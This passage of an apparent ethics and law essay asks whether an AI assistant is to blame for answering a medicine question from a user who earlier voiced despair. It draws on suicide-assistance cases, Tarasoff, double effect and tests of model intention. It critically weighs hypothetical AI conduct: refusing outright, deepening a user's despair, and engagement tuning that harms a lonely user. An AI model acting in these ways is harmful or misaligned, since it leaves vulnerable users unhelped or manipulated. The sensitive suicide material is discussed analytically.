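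Soft paternalism explains what is wrong with helping, but it requires the assistant to know both what the user intends and that the user is in no state to choose. Even a psychiatrist who has an hour with a patient in person can find the second hard to judge. When in doubt, the soft paternalist briefly delays the person to find out. An assistant can do this by asking how the user is before it gives a figure. Answering takes a nurse a few seconds and is far less of an imposition than being seized on a bridge, although the user may not answer truthfully.

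In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a court treated a suicide as something another person caused. Michelle Carter was 17 and Conrad Roy 18 when he died in Massachusetts in July 2014. They seldom met and communicated mostly by text message and phone. Roy had attempted suicide several times, and each time had abandoned the attempt or sought rescue. Carter at first urged him to get professional help, and in June 2014 she invited him to join her at a hospital where she was going for treatment, but he refused. In later messages she helped him plan, played down his fears for his family and scolded him for delaying. On 12 July he began an attempt and broke it off. By her own later account, Carter told him over the phone to go back, and he did. She could hear that he was in danger but called nobody.

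The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). The trial judge had found her earlier messages wanton or reckless too, but did not think they caused the death, because Roy was the cause of his own actions until he stopped. Carter gave her instruction after he had saved himself, and the court read the judge's finding to mean that the instruction overpowered his will. The court treated her recklessness as obvious and causation as the difficult issue. In Massachusetts, a prosecutor can prove recklessness by what the defendant knew or by what a reasonable person would have realised, and Carter's conduct met both tests. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in January 2020 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2020).

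Carter's knowledge of Roy counted against her both because it made her aware of the danger and because it gave her some control over him. An assistant that answers one question about a medicine may have the awareness without the control, since merely giving someone a figure doesn't overpower them. An assistant that had spent weeks urging on a wavering user, as some lawsuits against chatbot developers allege, would be much closer to Carter's position.

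### Making the help itself an offence

A legislature can avoid the puzzle by making assistance a separate crime. The helper is then the principal offender, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the person who died did anything wrong.

Under section 401 of California's Penal Code, anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide" commits a felony (FindLaw, *California Code, Penal Code*). The United Kingdom's Suicide Act 1961 abolished the crime of suicide in section 1 and made helping someone commit suicide an offence in section 2. Since Parliament amended section 2 in 2009, a person in England and Wales commits the offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide, with the intention of doing so. The helper need not have a particular person in mind, so a web page addressed to no one in particular could qualify.

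Minnesota's statute originally covered anyone who intentionally "advises, encourages, or assists" another person's suicide. Melchert-Dinkel posed online as a suicidal young nurse. He answered posts by Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old in Coventry, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Ottawa, and falsely told both that he would end his life too. In his last message, Drybrough wrote that he was scared and still hoped things might change. He died four days later, and Kajouji died in March 2008.

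Anderson struck out "advises" and "encourages" because they reached too much speech that was only loosely connected with any death, including general discussion and expressions of opinion. He upheld "assists", which means giving a person what they need to end their life, and held that words alone can do this if they instruct a specific individual. Justice Page dissented on this point, arguing that assistance required something more concrete than speech, such as supplying materials. He feared that the majority's reading could make publishers criminals. The majority replied that the statute did not apply to books because it covered only speech directed at an individual.

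After new findings in the case, the Minnesota Court of Appeals, in *State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2015), upheld the conviction for assisting the suicide of Drybrough, to whom Melchert-Dinkel had sent detailed instructions. Somebody else had also sent Drybrough instructions, but the court did not require Melchert-Dinkel's help to be the only cause. A developer's defence that the user could have found the same information elsewhere therefore may not settle the matter. The court reversed the conviction for attempting to assist Kajouji's suicide because Melchert-Dinkel had given her encouragement and comfort but few specific instructions.

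It is odd to punish the instructions and not the encouragement, since the false friendship was at least as cruel. The distinction comes from free-speech law and is a poor guide to blame. But it affects assistants heavily, because most of what they do is supply specific information to a specific person.

These laws require different states of mind:

| Law | What the helper does | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
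| California, Penal Code section 401 | Aids, advises or encourages another person's suicide | Acts deliberately |
| England and Wales, Suicide Act 1961, section 2 | Does something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide | Intends to encourage or assist it |
| Minnesota, since 2014 | Gives a specific person what they need for suicide | Has that purpose, or believes the act will bring about the result if it succeeds |
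| Massachusetts, involuntary manslaughter | Causes a death by wanton or reckless conduct | Knows of the grave danger, or misses what an ordinary person would have realised |

Suppose the assistant in the example notices the earlier remark, thinks it may well explain the question, and gives the bare figure anyway. It would probably lack the state of mind required by any of the first three laws, because its purpose is not to help the user die and it suspects that harm may follow without believing that it will. The Massachusetts standard could fit its state of mind, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the answer caused the death. So offences of this kind do not require a wrongful principal, but they do require more certainty about the user's intention than an assistant will usually have, such as that of a helper who has been told the plan.

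### A duty to protect

A helper may also be at fault for failing someone they were supposed to look after. A lifeguard who ignores a struggling swimmer is at fault in this way without being the swimmer's accomplice, whether or not the swimmer was doing wrong.

The best-known legal duty of this sort comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) proposes it as a model for AI companies. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his clinicians that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He then killed her, and her parents sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or ought to realise, that a patient is likely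 to attack someone identifiable must take reasonable care to protect that person.

The therapists had not helped Poddar. Their duty came from their relationship with him and from what they knew, or should have known, about the danger. By Lior's count, 29 American states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 more permit therapists to disclose threats, and four recognise no such duty.

*Tarasoff* concerned danger to someone else. Lior would consider extending the duty to companies whose users endanger themselves, perhaps by requiring them to warn the authorities or a designated relative, depending on the user's age and circumstances. Users, including adults, might name an emergency contact in advance. Companies could also restrict an account. Lior favours a narrow duty, limited at first to conversations that automated systems have already flagged. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for telling the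 police was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, wording that excludes users who endanger only themselves.

There are good reasons for keeping the duty narrow. Even trained therapists find violence hard to predict, and the staff who review flagged conversations may have no clinical training. A company with millions of users would raise far more false alarms than a therapist with a limited number of patients. A broad duty could also push companies into surveillance that governments might exploit. These objections are strongest against a duty to tell outsiders and much weaker against a duty to respond with care inside the conversation, where the person at risk is already present and nobody has to break a confidence. If the assistant says that the earlier remark worried it, asks whether the user is safe and tells them where to find help, a false alarm leads to little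 more than an embarrassed reply.

Whether an assistant, or its developer, owes any such duty is much less settled. A passenger who overhears a stranger's despairing remark on a train has no legal duty to follow it up. A therapist is trained and has accepted the patient for a fee. The assistant falls somewhere between them, because its developer invites people to talk to it about anything, as the user in the example has done, but it is not a clinician. The case for a duty seems fairly strong after forty messages that include a remark like that one, and weak when a stranger asks a single factual question.

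If the duty exists, it applies once the assistant knows that the user is in danger or has evidence from which a reasonable assistant would have recognised this. The assistant need not establish that the user intends to misuse the answer or has lost the capacity to choose. How much an earlier remark proves about the danger is a separate problem. An assistant that declines to give the figure and changes the subject is not complicit, but it may still have failed the user by staying silent about the danger.

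### Risks that people are entitled to take

An adult may object to this protection. People climb mountains, ride motorcycles, go on fasts and refuse medical treatment, and they are entitled to accurate information about what they are doing. An assistant that treats every dangerous interest as a sign that the user is unwell insults most of those who ask and leaves them worse informed. Mill thought people should warn a man about a danger and then let him choose, and telling someone a medicine's safe limit is one way to warn them.

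Some requests about death are also considered ones. California's End of Life Option Act lets terminally ill adults who meet its conditions end their lives with a doctor's help. LegiScan's *CA AB282*, a bill that amended section 401, states that the law does not treat actions under the Act as suicide or assisted suicide. Outside such schemes, the same criminal statute can cover morally very different helpers. Final Exit Network, a right-to-die organisation that meant to serve settled wishes, gave guidance to members who were contemplating suicide. As the Minnesota Court of Appeals reports in *State of Minnesota v. Final Exit Network, Inc* (2016), the trial court found it guilty of assisting a suicide after a jury trial, under the same statute that covered Melchert-Dinkel, who preyed on wavering people.

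Dorf on Law's *Suicide, Speech, and the Constitution* (2014) argues that if some people have a constitutional right to end their lives, a ban on assisting them through speech could deter others from legitimately telling them what they need to know. It suggests that the Minnesota court should therefore perhaps have struck down "assists" as well, as applied to speech. The premise that such a right exists is contested, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court held that there is no fundamental right to assistance in suicide.

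The objection from autonomy is strongest against coercion. Mill was writing about seizing a man, and Feinberg about sending people to prison. An assistant that declines to answer does neither, but refusals can still restrict people when a few assistants answer a large share of the public's questions and all refuse the same thing. Respect for autonomy is therefore a reason to answer, though this reason weakens as evidence grows that the user is in no state to decide, and it does not justify ignoring a remark the user chose to make.

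Claude's Constitution tells the assistant to respect people's choices within their own purview even if they may harm themselves, as with a legal but very dangerous activity or a risky personal venture. The assistant can voice concern but should accept that the decision belongs to the user. Askell and Carlsmith list consent and the vulnerability of those involved as separate factors in how much a possible harm should count. Consent applies, for example, when a user wants information that could hurt only themselves. Because vulnerable people are more likely to use consumer products than to reach the model directly through its API, the document calls for more care in consumer products.

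The assistant can give a user's consent some weight and still be cautious because of who may be writing, so it doesn't have to decide whether the consent is valid before it takes extra care. The default settings follow the same pattern. Users may ask for franker discussion of activities that mainly endanger themselves, but the assistant should be less willing if there is any sign that it is talking to a minor. If there are no signs of risk, users may also tell it to stop suggesting professional help, for instance because they only want to vent. Askell and Carlsmith include the guidelines for talking safely about suicide and self-harm among the defaults that a business building on the model can turn off, for example for medical providers, but not among those that a user can.

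Under one of the document's principles, someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. That is reasonable when a man lies about whose email account he wants to enter, but it works less well when the user is the person at risk. If a suicidal user falsely claims to be a nurse, the principle shifts responsibility onto the person who was hurt. The assistant may well be innocent, but the better reason to think so is that the claim was believable in that conversation. If the user has said they see no reason to go on, the claim is less reassuring than it looks, even if it is true, because nurses can be suicidal too.

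A patient who asks how assisted dying works in California is in a different position from the user in the example. The assistant can answer without treating the question as an emergency, explaining who qualifies and how to raise the subject with a doctor. It doesn't have to decide whether the wish is settled, because the Act gives that judgment to doctors, who can examine the patient.

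## Intended harm and foreseen harm

A case against someone who helped a user hurt themselves can start from the harm, even if the user did nothing wrong. The principle of double effect also starts from harm. It holds that people may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, a harm that they may not aim at. Suppose an assistant gives out a medicine's safe limit for the sake of carers and nurses, while suspecting that this particular user is neither. The principle seems an obvious way to justify that answer.

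### From self-defence to four conditions

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas took up the question *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* and answered that "nothing hinders one act from having two effects". A man who fights off an attacker saves his own life and may also kill the attacker. Aquinas thought the man acts lawfully if he intends only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs.

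Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas's account of self-defense is the modern principle of double effect. *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (Mangan, 1949) discusses a dissertation by Vicente Alonso, who read Aquinas as letting the defender choose the attacker's death as a means, but not as the ultimate end. Mangan replied that, in Aquinas's usage, people intend their means as well as their ends. If Alonso is right, Aquinas was more permissive than his successors, who forbid grave harm even as a means. *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness* (Cataldo, 2022) traces the first explicit statement of the principle's full set of conditions to the Jesuit theologian Jean-Pierre Gury in 1850.

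In Mangan's wording, a person may do something that they foresee will have a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold together:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The usual example compares two wartime pilots. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that nearby civilians will die. Many people condemn the terror bomber and excuse the tactical bomber, even if both are certain to kill the same number. The terror bomber fails the second and third conditions because his plan works by killing civilians.

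The entry adds that any plausible version also requires people to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, who writes about the ethics of war, argued that this can mean accepting extra risk or giving up part of the benefit. A pilot may have to fly lower, at some danger to himself, if that would spare the civilians.

"Proportionately grave" is vague, and theologians tried to make the term more precise. Cataldo attributes five standards to Catholic moral handbooks: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strongly the person is obliged to prevent it. Because certainty is only one of these standards, a small chance of a terrible outcome can weigh more than a near certainty of a trivial one.

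### Three replies to one question

In the running example, the user asks for a medicine's safe limit long after making a despairing remark. The assistant could give a full answer, including the limit and the factors that change it, without mentioning the remark. It could give a partial answer with support, in which it mentions the remark, asks whether the user is safe, says where to find help, and tells them to keep to the dose on the packet and ask a pharmacist anything more specific. Or it could refuse to discuss the medicine and move on.

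| Condition | Full answer | Partial answer with support | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act is good or indifferent | Yes: this is ordinary safety information | Yes | Yes: people may usually decline a question |
| The assistant intends only the good effect | Yes, if it aims to inform | Yes, if it aims to inform and protect | Yes, if it aims to protect |
| The harm is not the means | Yes: informing a carer does not require anyone's injury | Yes | Yes: an honest user's ignorance protects nobody |
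| The reason is proportionate | Doubtful after the remark | Yes | Doubtful: the packet gives the same figure |
| The assistant minimises the harm | No: a safer reply was available | Yes, as far as text allows | No: it leaves a user in danger alone |

All three replies meet the first three conditions, so the assistant's choice between them depends on the last two rows.

Cataldo's five standards give a mixed result for the full answer. The possible harm is as severe as harm can be. It depends little on the answer, because the figure is printed on the packet, and the answer is not very close to the harm, because the user would still have to decide and act. The harm is more likely given the remark, but far from certain. After forty messages, the assistant has a fairly strong obligation to look after the user. Without the remark, the probability and the obligation would both be lower, and a full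 answer would be easy to justify. Sensible people could disagree about whether the benefit to a carer is large enough to justify it when the remark is included.

They needn't resolve that disagreement, because the duty to minimise harm settles most of the remaining question. The partial answer gives a carer nearly everything they need, and its only drawback for them is one slightly awkward question. If the assistant gives the full answer, it accepts an avoidable risk for very little benefit. But if the partial answer left out something a carer urgently needed, such as what to do about a dose somebody had already taken, withholding it would itself be a harm and would weaken the case for the partial answer.

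A refusal adds nothing to what the user can do, but it may force a carer to guess, and it may lead a user in danger to conclude that raising the subject ends the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against confusing the distinction between intended and foreseen harm with the distinction between causing and allowing harm. A refusal at most allows harm, which may make it easier to defend, but the assistant still needs a good enough reason to leave the user without help.

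Philosophers often use double effect to excuse doctors whose pain relief hastens a dying patient's death. According to the encyclopedia, specialists have repeatedly found that appropriate pain relief rarely does this, and the mistaken belief that it does may lead doctors to leave patients in pain. Likewise, an assistant that overestimates how often a safety question leads to harm will leave carers worse informed without making anyone safer.

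Foreseeing a harm without intending it does not by itself excuse causing it. A doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with something that will kill the patient by saying that the death was only a side effect. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* observes that a small but significant risk of fatal allergic reactions might be far less acceptable in a medicine for acne. The problem in both cases is not anyone's intentions.

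Critics such as Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre go further and argue that once someone explains why a particular harm is permissible, those reasons alone justify it and double effect adds nothing. They seem to be right about the three replies, since deleting the second and third conditions would change none of the verdicts. But the conditions do exclude some other replies. For example, an assistant might deliberately deepen a user's despair in the hope that the user will finally call a doctor. Even if this sometimes worked, the assistant would be using a grave harm as a means, and a defender of double effect could object to that without first counting successes and failures.

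The example also differs from the bombing in the certainty of harm. The tactical bomber's raid both destroys the target and kills civilians, whereas the assistant's answer to a single user normally either helps that person stay safe or helps them come to harm. The assistant therefore accepts a risk of harm. The encyclopedia discusses rescues with the same structure, such as a parent who throws a child from a burning building, and points out that the rescuer intends to impose a risk because the risky act is the rescue. The assistant's position is a little better because the chance that someone will misuse the figure contributes nothing to informing a carer, so it can remain a side effect.

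### When the harm passes through someone else's choice

Unlike a bomb, a figure on a screen causes harm only if a person acts on it. Catholic writers discuss such cases as forms of cooperation. *The nature of material cooperation and moral complicity* (Barrera, 2011) quotes the classic statement by Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian. Cooperation is formal, and always wrong, when the helper shares the other person's bad will. It is material when the helper contributes to the bad action without sharing the intention. Material cooperation is permissible if the helper's own act is good or morally neutral and the reason for it is proportionate to the gravity of the wrong and the closeness of the help.

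Oderberg (2017), in *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, treats material cooperation as an application of double effect and adapts its conditions to helpers. The third condition forbids helpers to profit from the wrong itself. In one example, Tom lends Vincent money for a boat that Vincent will use to traffic people, and Vincent will repay him double from the proceeds. Tom dislikes trafficking, but he benefits through it. A developer that charges every user the same does not profit from a user's wrongdoing in this way.

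Oderberg considers proportionality by far the most important condition for helpers, and the hardest to apply. A helper needs a graver reason the more probable the harm is, the closer the help is to it, and the harder it would be for the principal to manage without the help. Help is close to the harm when few significant causal steps separate them, even if those steps take a long time. A man who sets up a roadblock for a terrorist weeks before an explosion is still close to it if little else has to happen in between. So a user's waiting a month before acting does not by itself reduce the assistant's share in the harm. It counts more in the assistant's favour if the user could easily have managed without its help. Oderberg contrasts giving a fraudster a password that nobody else could supply with giving him one he could easily get elsewhere, and a figure from a packet is clearly like the second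 password.

An assistant can know a user's intention without sharing it, because an intention is part of a person's own plan, and two people can take the same step under different plans. Watt (2021), in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, gives the example of a taxi driver who takes a passenger to a place where she will do something he thinks wrong. He may intend only that she arrive at the address. Knowing her purpose gives him a reason to refuse the fare, and Watt thinks he should, but it doesn't change what he intends. Watt says that such unintended help is "by no means always justified". Blaming a knowing helper therefore doesn't require claiming that the helper intended the harm.

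A helper can still gradually come to share the intention. Watt considers someone who urges a gunman to aim only at the legs. Even if the motive is kind, this person intends the gunman to shoot, so the cooperation is formal. Telling him not to aim at the head would only be telling him what not to do. The same problem arises with the man in the earlier example who wants to get into his former wife's email. An assistant that tells him to delete nothing discourages a further wrong, but one that suggests he read only the messages about their children has begun planning an intrusion with him. The difference in wording may be slight, and many people would forgive the second reply as an attempt to limit the damage. But once a helper shares the wrongful aim, double effect is no defence, because the principle applies only to acts that are not already wrong, as Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about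 Formal Cooperation* (2012) points out.

For the same reason, stating a fact is safer than directing a series of steps. An assistant that states a medicine's safe limit intends the user to know it, while one that guides the man through the intrusion, correcting him as he goes, intends each step it tells him to take. It may have no interest in the mail, but the steps are wrong in his circumstances, and it is hard to intend all of them without also intending the intrusion.

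### Drawing the line between means and side effect

That last argument relies on the idea that some harms are too close to what an agent is doing to count as side effects. This idea has troubled defenders of double effect for decades, because nobody has managed to say exactly how close a harm must be.

Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, discusses two well-known puzzles. Jonathan Bennett suggested that the terror bomber needs civilians only to look dead for long enough to demoralise the enemy, so their deaths are not his means. Delaney answers that the bomber produces this appearance by killing them, which makes the killing a means after all. In Mark Johnston's harder puzzle, an enemy in an impregnable fortress will surrender if its screens register nuclear explosions over civilian targets. Because the screens detect only the explosions, an attacker could say that the deaths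 play no part in the plan, and on a strict reading this would be true.

Delaney objects to simply ruling that such deaths count as intended. He calls this "backsolving", which means deciding first that an act is wrong and then classifying the harm as intended to get that result. This makes the principle circular. He appeals instead to Philippa Foot's notion of felt closeness. A rational person can't intend to detonate a nuclear weapon over a town without intending to kill the people in it, because the detonation and the deaths are too closely connected. Delaney admits that the notion is vague, so he endorses it with reservations.

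Closeness matters more for some requests than for others. If a user asks for a message that will terrify his former wife, the assistant can't plausibly claim that it intended only vivid prose, because the message succeeds by terrifying her. In the medicine example, the figure leads to harm only through the user's own decision, and most people who receive the figure come to no harm. Receiving the figure and being harmed are therefore not close in Foot's sense, even though one may lead to the other.

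Warren Quinn drew the line differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. On his account, an agent exercises harmful direct agency when they deliberately involve someone in something to further a purpose and that involvement harms the person. The harm itself need not serve the purpose. Johnston's attacker therefore still exercises harmful direct agency, because the plan targets the civilians whether or not it requires their deaths. Quinn thought such agency could sometimes be justified, but only by a larger benefit than harmful indirect agency would require.

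Quinn's test covers some conduct that the original principle misses. Suppose a developer tunes its assistant to keep lonely users talking for as long as possible, and one user gives up his friends and becomes ill. Nobody wanted him to become ill, and the developer gained nothing from his illness. But the developer's plan depended on involving him in long conversations, and that involvement harmed him.

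The test is less helpful with the medicine question. The assistant deliberately informs whoever is asking, and if that person uses the figure to hurt themselves, the harm comes partly from what the assistant did with them. By the same reasoning, as the encyclopedia notes, a surgeon whose risky operation fails has harmed the patient through direct agency. Someone who pushes a soldier onto a grenade to save his comrades has also harmed him this way, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that a soldier who throws himself on it must likewise intend the harm as a means. Some of these acts are plainly permissible, so Quinn's distinction is less useful for judging well-meant help that goes wrong than for identifying people who exploit others.

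Another worry is that people may not judge intentions neutrally. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable new programme. Some participants read that the programme would also harm the environment, and others that it would help. In both versions, the chairman says he cares only about profit and not at all about the environmental effect, which then occurs as predicted. Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had not helped it intentionally.

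Knobe got a similar result when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill without caring what happens to them. Across the two experiments, participants gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was bad, but 1.4 for praise when it was good. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

Philosophers now call this the Knobe effect, and it directly threatens the doctrine of double effect. If people call a harm intended because they already disapprove of it, they can't then use the intention to explain their disapproval. Other explanations are less damaging. Richard Holton, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that knowingly violating a norm is enough to violate it intentionally, while intentionally complying with one requires aiming to comply. Lymer and Blomberg (2019),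 in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, object that Knobe interpreted an abstract version of the chairman story that differs significantly from the one participants read. The chairman states his indifference aloud, which people rarely do innocently.

Whichever explanation is right, anyone who reads a conversation after its user has died should expect to read more intention into the assistant's replies than was there. They would do better to establish what the assistant was trying to do, if it can try to do anything, before deciding how much to blame it.

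### Whether a language model can intend anything

One approach defines intention by what a system's choices depend on, without reference to its inner life. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good with that outcome guaranteed. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He would still start it if something else were going to destroy the car, so he does not intend to destroy it.

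Slightly simplified, their condition compares the course of action the agent takes, π, with an alternative, π′:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with outcome Y fixed as it would be under π)

EU is expected utility, which measures how well things go by the agent's own standards. Y may be a group of outcomes with no unnecessary ones, which excludes side effects. Suppose an assistant values informing the user at 1 and the risk of harm at −0.4. Answering is then worth 0.6 and declining is worth 0. If the user were certain to learn the figure anyway, with the same risk, declining would also be worth 0.6, so the assistant intends to inform them. If only the risk of harm were present regardless of what the assistant did, declining would be worth −0.4, less than the 0.6 for answering, so the assistant does not intend the harm.

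Nobody can read these values off a real model, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. The two versions agree when the system reliably chooses the best action in every altered situation and switches actions only when the new one is strictly better. They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking a medicine, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it answered the question. By this test, it had intended for help to be on the way. They also instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said it, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

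The behavioural test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made it recognise what it was translating. An intervention has to change the outcome without also changing what the model detects, which is difficult to do with language.

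In a related test of the medicine example, a researcher could remove the harm by adding a line saying that a nurse keeps the medicine and gives out every dose, then compare the replies with and without it. If the assistant became less willing to answer, the harm might have been part of its reason for answering. If it answered more fully, it had been treating the harm as a reason to hold back. If nothing changed, the harm had played no part in its choice. That last result would clear the assistant of intending harm, but it could still be blamed on other grounds, because Knobe's chairman, who doesn't care whether his program harms the environment, would get the same result.

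On other accounts of intention, behavior over time is also evidence. The AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque define intention as choice with commitment. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that, on their account, agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed but need not intend every side effect they expect. An assistant that intended to harm a user would presumably try again if its first answer had no effect, much as GPT-4 kept hinting at bananas. A single reply can show very little of this persistence.

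Many writers doubt that language models have real intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that they have the intentionality or forms of agency that people attribute to them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that they can't have even the implicit intentions that give a speaker's words a particular meaning. It discusses Mandelkern and Linzen, who see no clear argument either way on whether models can have lightweight intentions of this kind.

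In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that because present AI agents lack human-like intentions, a rule that makes liability depend on intention might immunise whoever uses them. They recommend objective standards of conduct and regard the people who design, deploy and use the systems as the responsible parties. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) set out factors for treating a system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. They apply these factors to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider.

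If only developers intend, the second and third conditions apply to plans they made before the conversation began. A developer that releases a general assistant to inform people will nearly always meet these conditions, and nothing a user says at message three can change what the developer intended months earlier. This view therefore has difficulty explaining why the remark should matter. The functional reading can explain it, because the remark can change what the assistant's answer depends on. That reading seems better for judging a reply, provided that nobody treats it as a discovery about the model's inner life. But the choice between the two views matters less than one might expect. Proportionality and the duty to minimise harm separated the three replies, and people can apply both without deciding whether anything intended the reply.

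### Foreseen and merely foreseeable

Double effect covers harms that the agent foresees. A harm is merely foreseeable when the agent did not expect it but a reasonable agent with the same information would have. Cataldo limits the principle to cases where the agent has more than a general awareness of a risk, because someone who never thought of a harm cannot have had a proportionate reason for permitting it.

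Lawyers treat a harmful side effect as intended if it was extremely likely to follow from what the agent meant to do. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* describes this as oblique intent, a term from Jeremy Bentham. If Bob lights a fire for some other purpose and it is sure to reach Alice's car, he obliquely intends to destroy the car. An assistant that can't verify a user's intent will seldom be that certain that its help will lead to harm, so it will seldom count as obliquely intending the harm.

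The difference between foreseen and foreseeable harm matters more for assistants. An assistant that notices the earlier remark and gives the bare figure anyway has foreseen the harm, and it will struggle to give the justification it owes. If the remark never affects its reasoning or its reply, the harm was only foreseeable. Oddly, the more attentive assistant faces the harder test, and one might conclude that it would have done better not to notice the remark.

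Aquinas blocked that conclusion in the next article of the *Summa*, on killing by chance. He held that someone who takes due care in a lawful occupation is not guilty if another person dies as a result, but that someone who fails to take due care may be guilty of murder, even without intending the death. Weiss (2017) reads him more strictly, as forbidding people to cause the death of the innocent in any foreseen or foreseeable way, intended or not. This minority reading would also forbid what the tactical bomber does. On either reading, double effect does not excuse the inattentive assistant, which has to answer for its inattention.

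A person can also correctly foresee harm without knowing who will cause it. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre remarks that a bus driver can reasonably foresee that some passengers will use the ride to do evil. He does not know which passengers will do so, and he lets everyone board.

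## Knowing that some users will do harm, but not which

The bus driver has general knowledge, meaning he knows that some of his many passengers will misuse his help but not which ones. He would have specific knowledge if a passenger told him she was on her way to set fire to a shop. Few people think that general knowledge obliges him to empty the bus, or that he would be innocent if he drove her to the shop after she told him her plan. A developer with millions of users always has general knowledge. It can be practically certain that somebody will misuse what its assistant says about medicines, locks or passwords, and the Model Penal Code defines knowledge of a harmful result as practical certainty. Taken at face value, that definition would make every answer on those subjects a knowing contribution to harm.

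### Certainty that comes from scale

Road building raises a similar problem. An engineer who plans a motorway can predict from accident figures that several people will die on it in its first ten years. Nobody thinks of the engineer as a killer, but a driver who steers into a pedestrian, practically certain that the impact will be fatal, is one. Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of tort and criminal law, calls the engineer's state of mind statistical knowledge and the driver's individualised knowledge. He argues that individualised knowledge is ordinarily much more culpable, and that the large scale of an activity does not by itself mean that its harms are caused knowingly.

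Some simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who ask a certain question will misuse the answer. If the askers are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* answers goes to a misuser is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of helping at least one person do harm is 0.1 per cent for one answer, 63 per cent for 1,000 answers and more than 99 per cent for 5,000. Yet the five-thousandth answer is no more dangerous than the first. If certainty that at least one answer would help someone do harm made every answer a knowing contribution, the developer could avoid making knowing contributions by splitting itself into a hundred small companies, each giving too few answers to be certain.

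Whether a contribution to harm is knowing therefore depends on which act one is judging. A developer who releases an assistant can be practically certain that some harm will follow, but a single reply carries a one-in-a-thousand risk. That reply is not a knowing contribution to harm, though it could still be reckless if the risk is substantial and nothing justifies it.

Someone who poisons one jar among a thousand on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will buy it, but he is as guilty as if he had picked his victim, so ignorance of who will be hurt can't be what excuses the engineer. The poisoner's act makes a death practically certain and does nobody any good. The engineer's road carries millions of people safely, and the engineer cannot close it only to the journeys that will end badly. The best reason for treating the two kinds of knowledge differently is probably that a helper with specific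 knowledge can prevent the harm by refusing one person, while a helper with only general knowledge would have to refuse everyone.

People are still responsible for ignoring a risk they know about only in general terms. An engineer who knows that a sharp bend will kill people, and leaves out a cheap crash barrier, is reckless even if he doesn't know who will die, because he is aware of the risk and has no good reason to take it. A developer is also reckless if it can see from its own records that one kind of answer regularly helps people stalk their former partners, and it doesn't make a small change to the answer that would prevent most of the harm.

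### What the publisher of a murder manual conceded

Courts have had to decide how far a business is liable when it knows that some customers will do harm but not which ones. One extreme case began in 1993, when James Perry murdered three people in Maryland for money, following instructions in *Hit Man*, Paladin Press's manual for contract killers. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting him. Paladin argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech was a complete defence.

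To get a ruling on that point alone, Paladin conceded that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, that it "intended and had knowledge" that they would use it to plan and carry out murders, and that it had assisted Perry in the murders in this case (*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, 4th Cir. 1997). The trial judge still dismissed the claim. The Fourth Circuit reversed the dismissal and sent the case back for trial, but Paladin settled before the trial took place.

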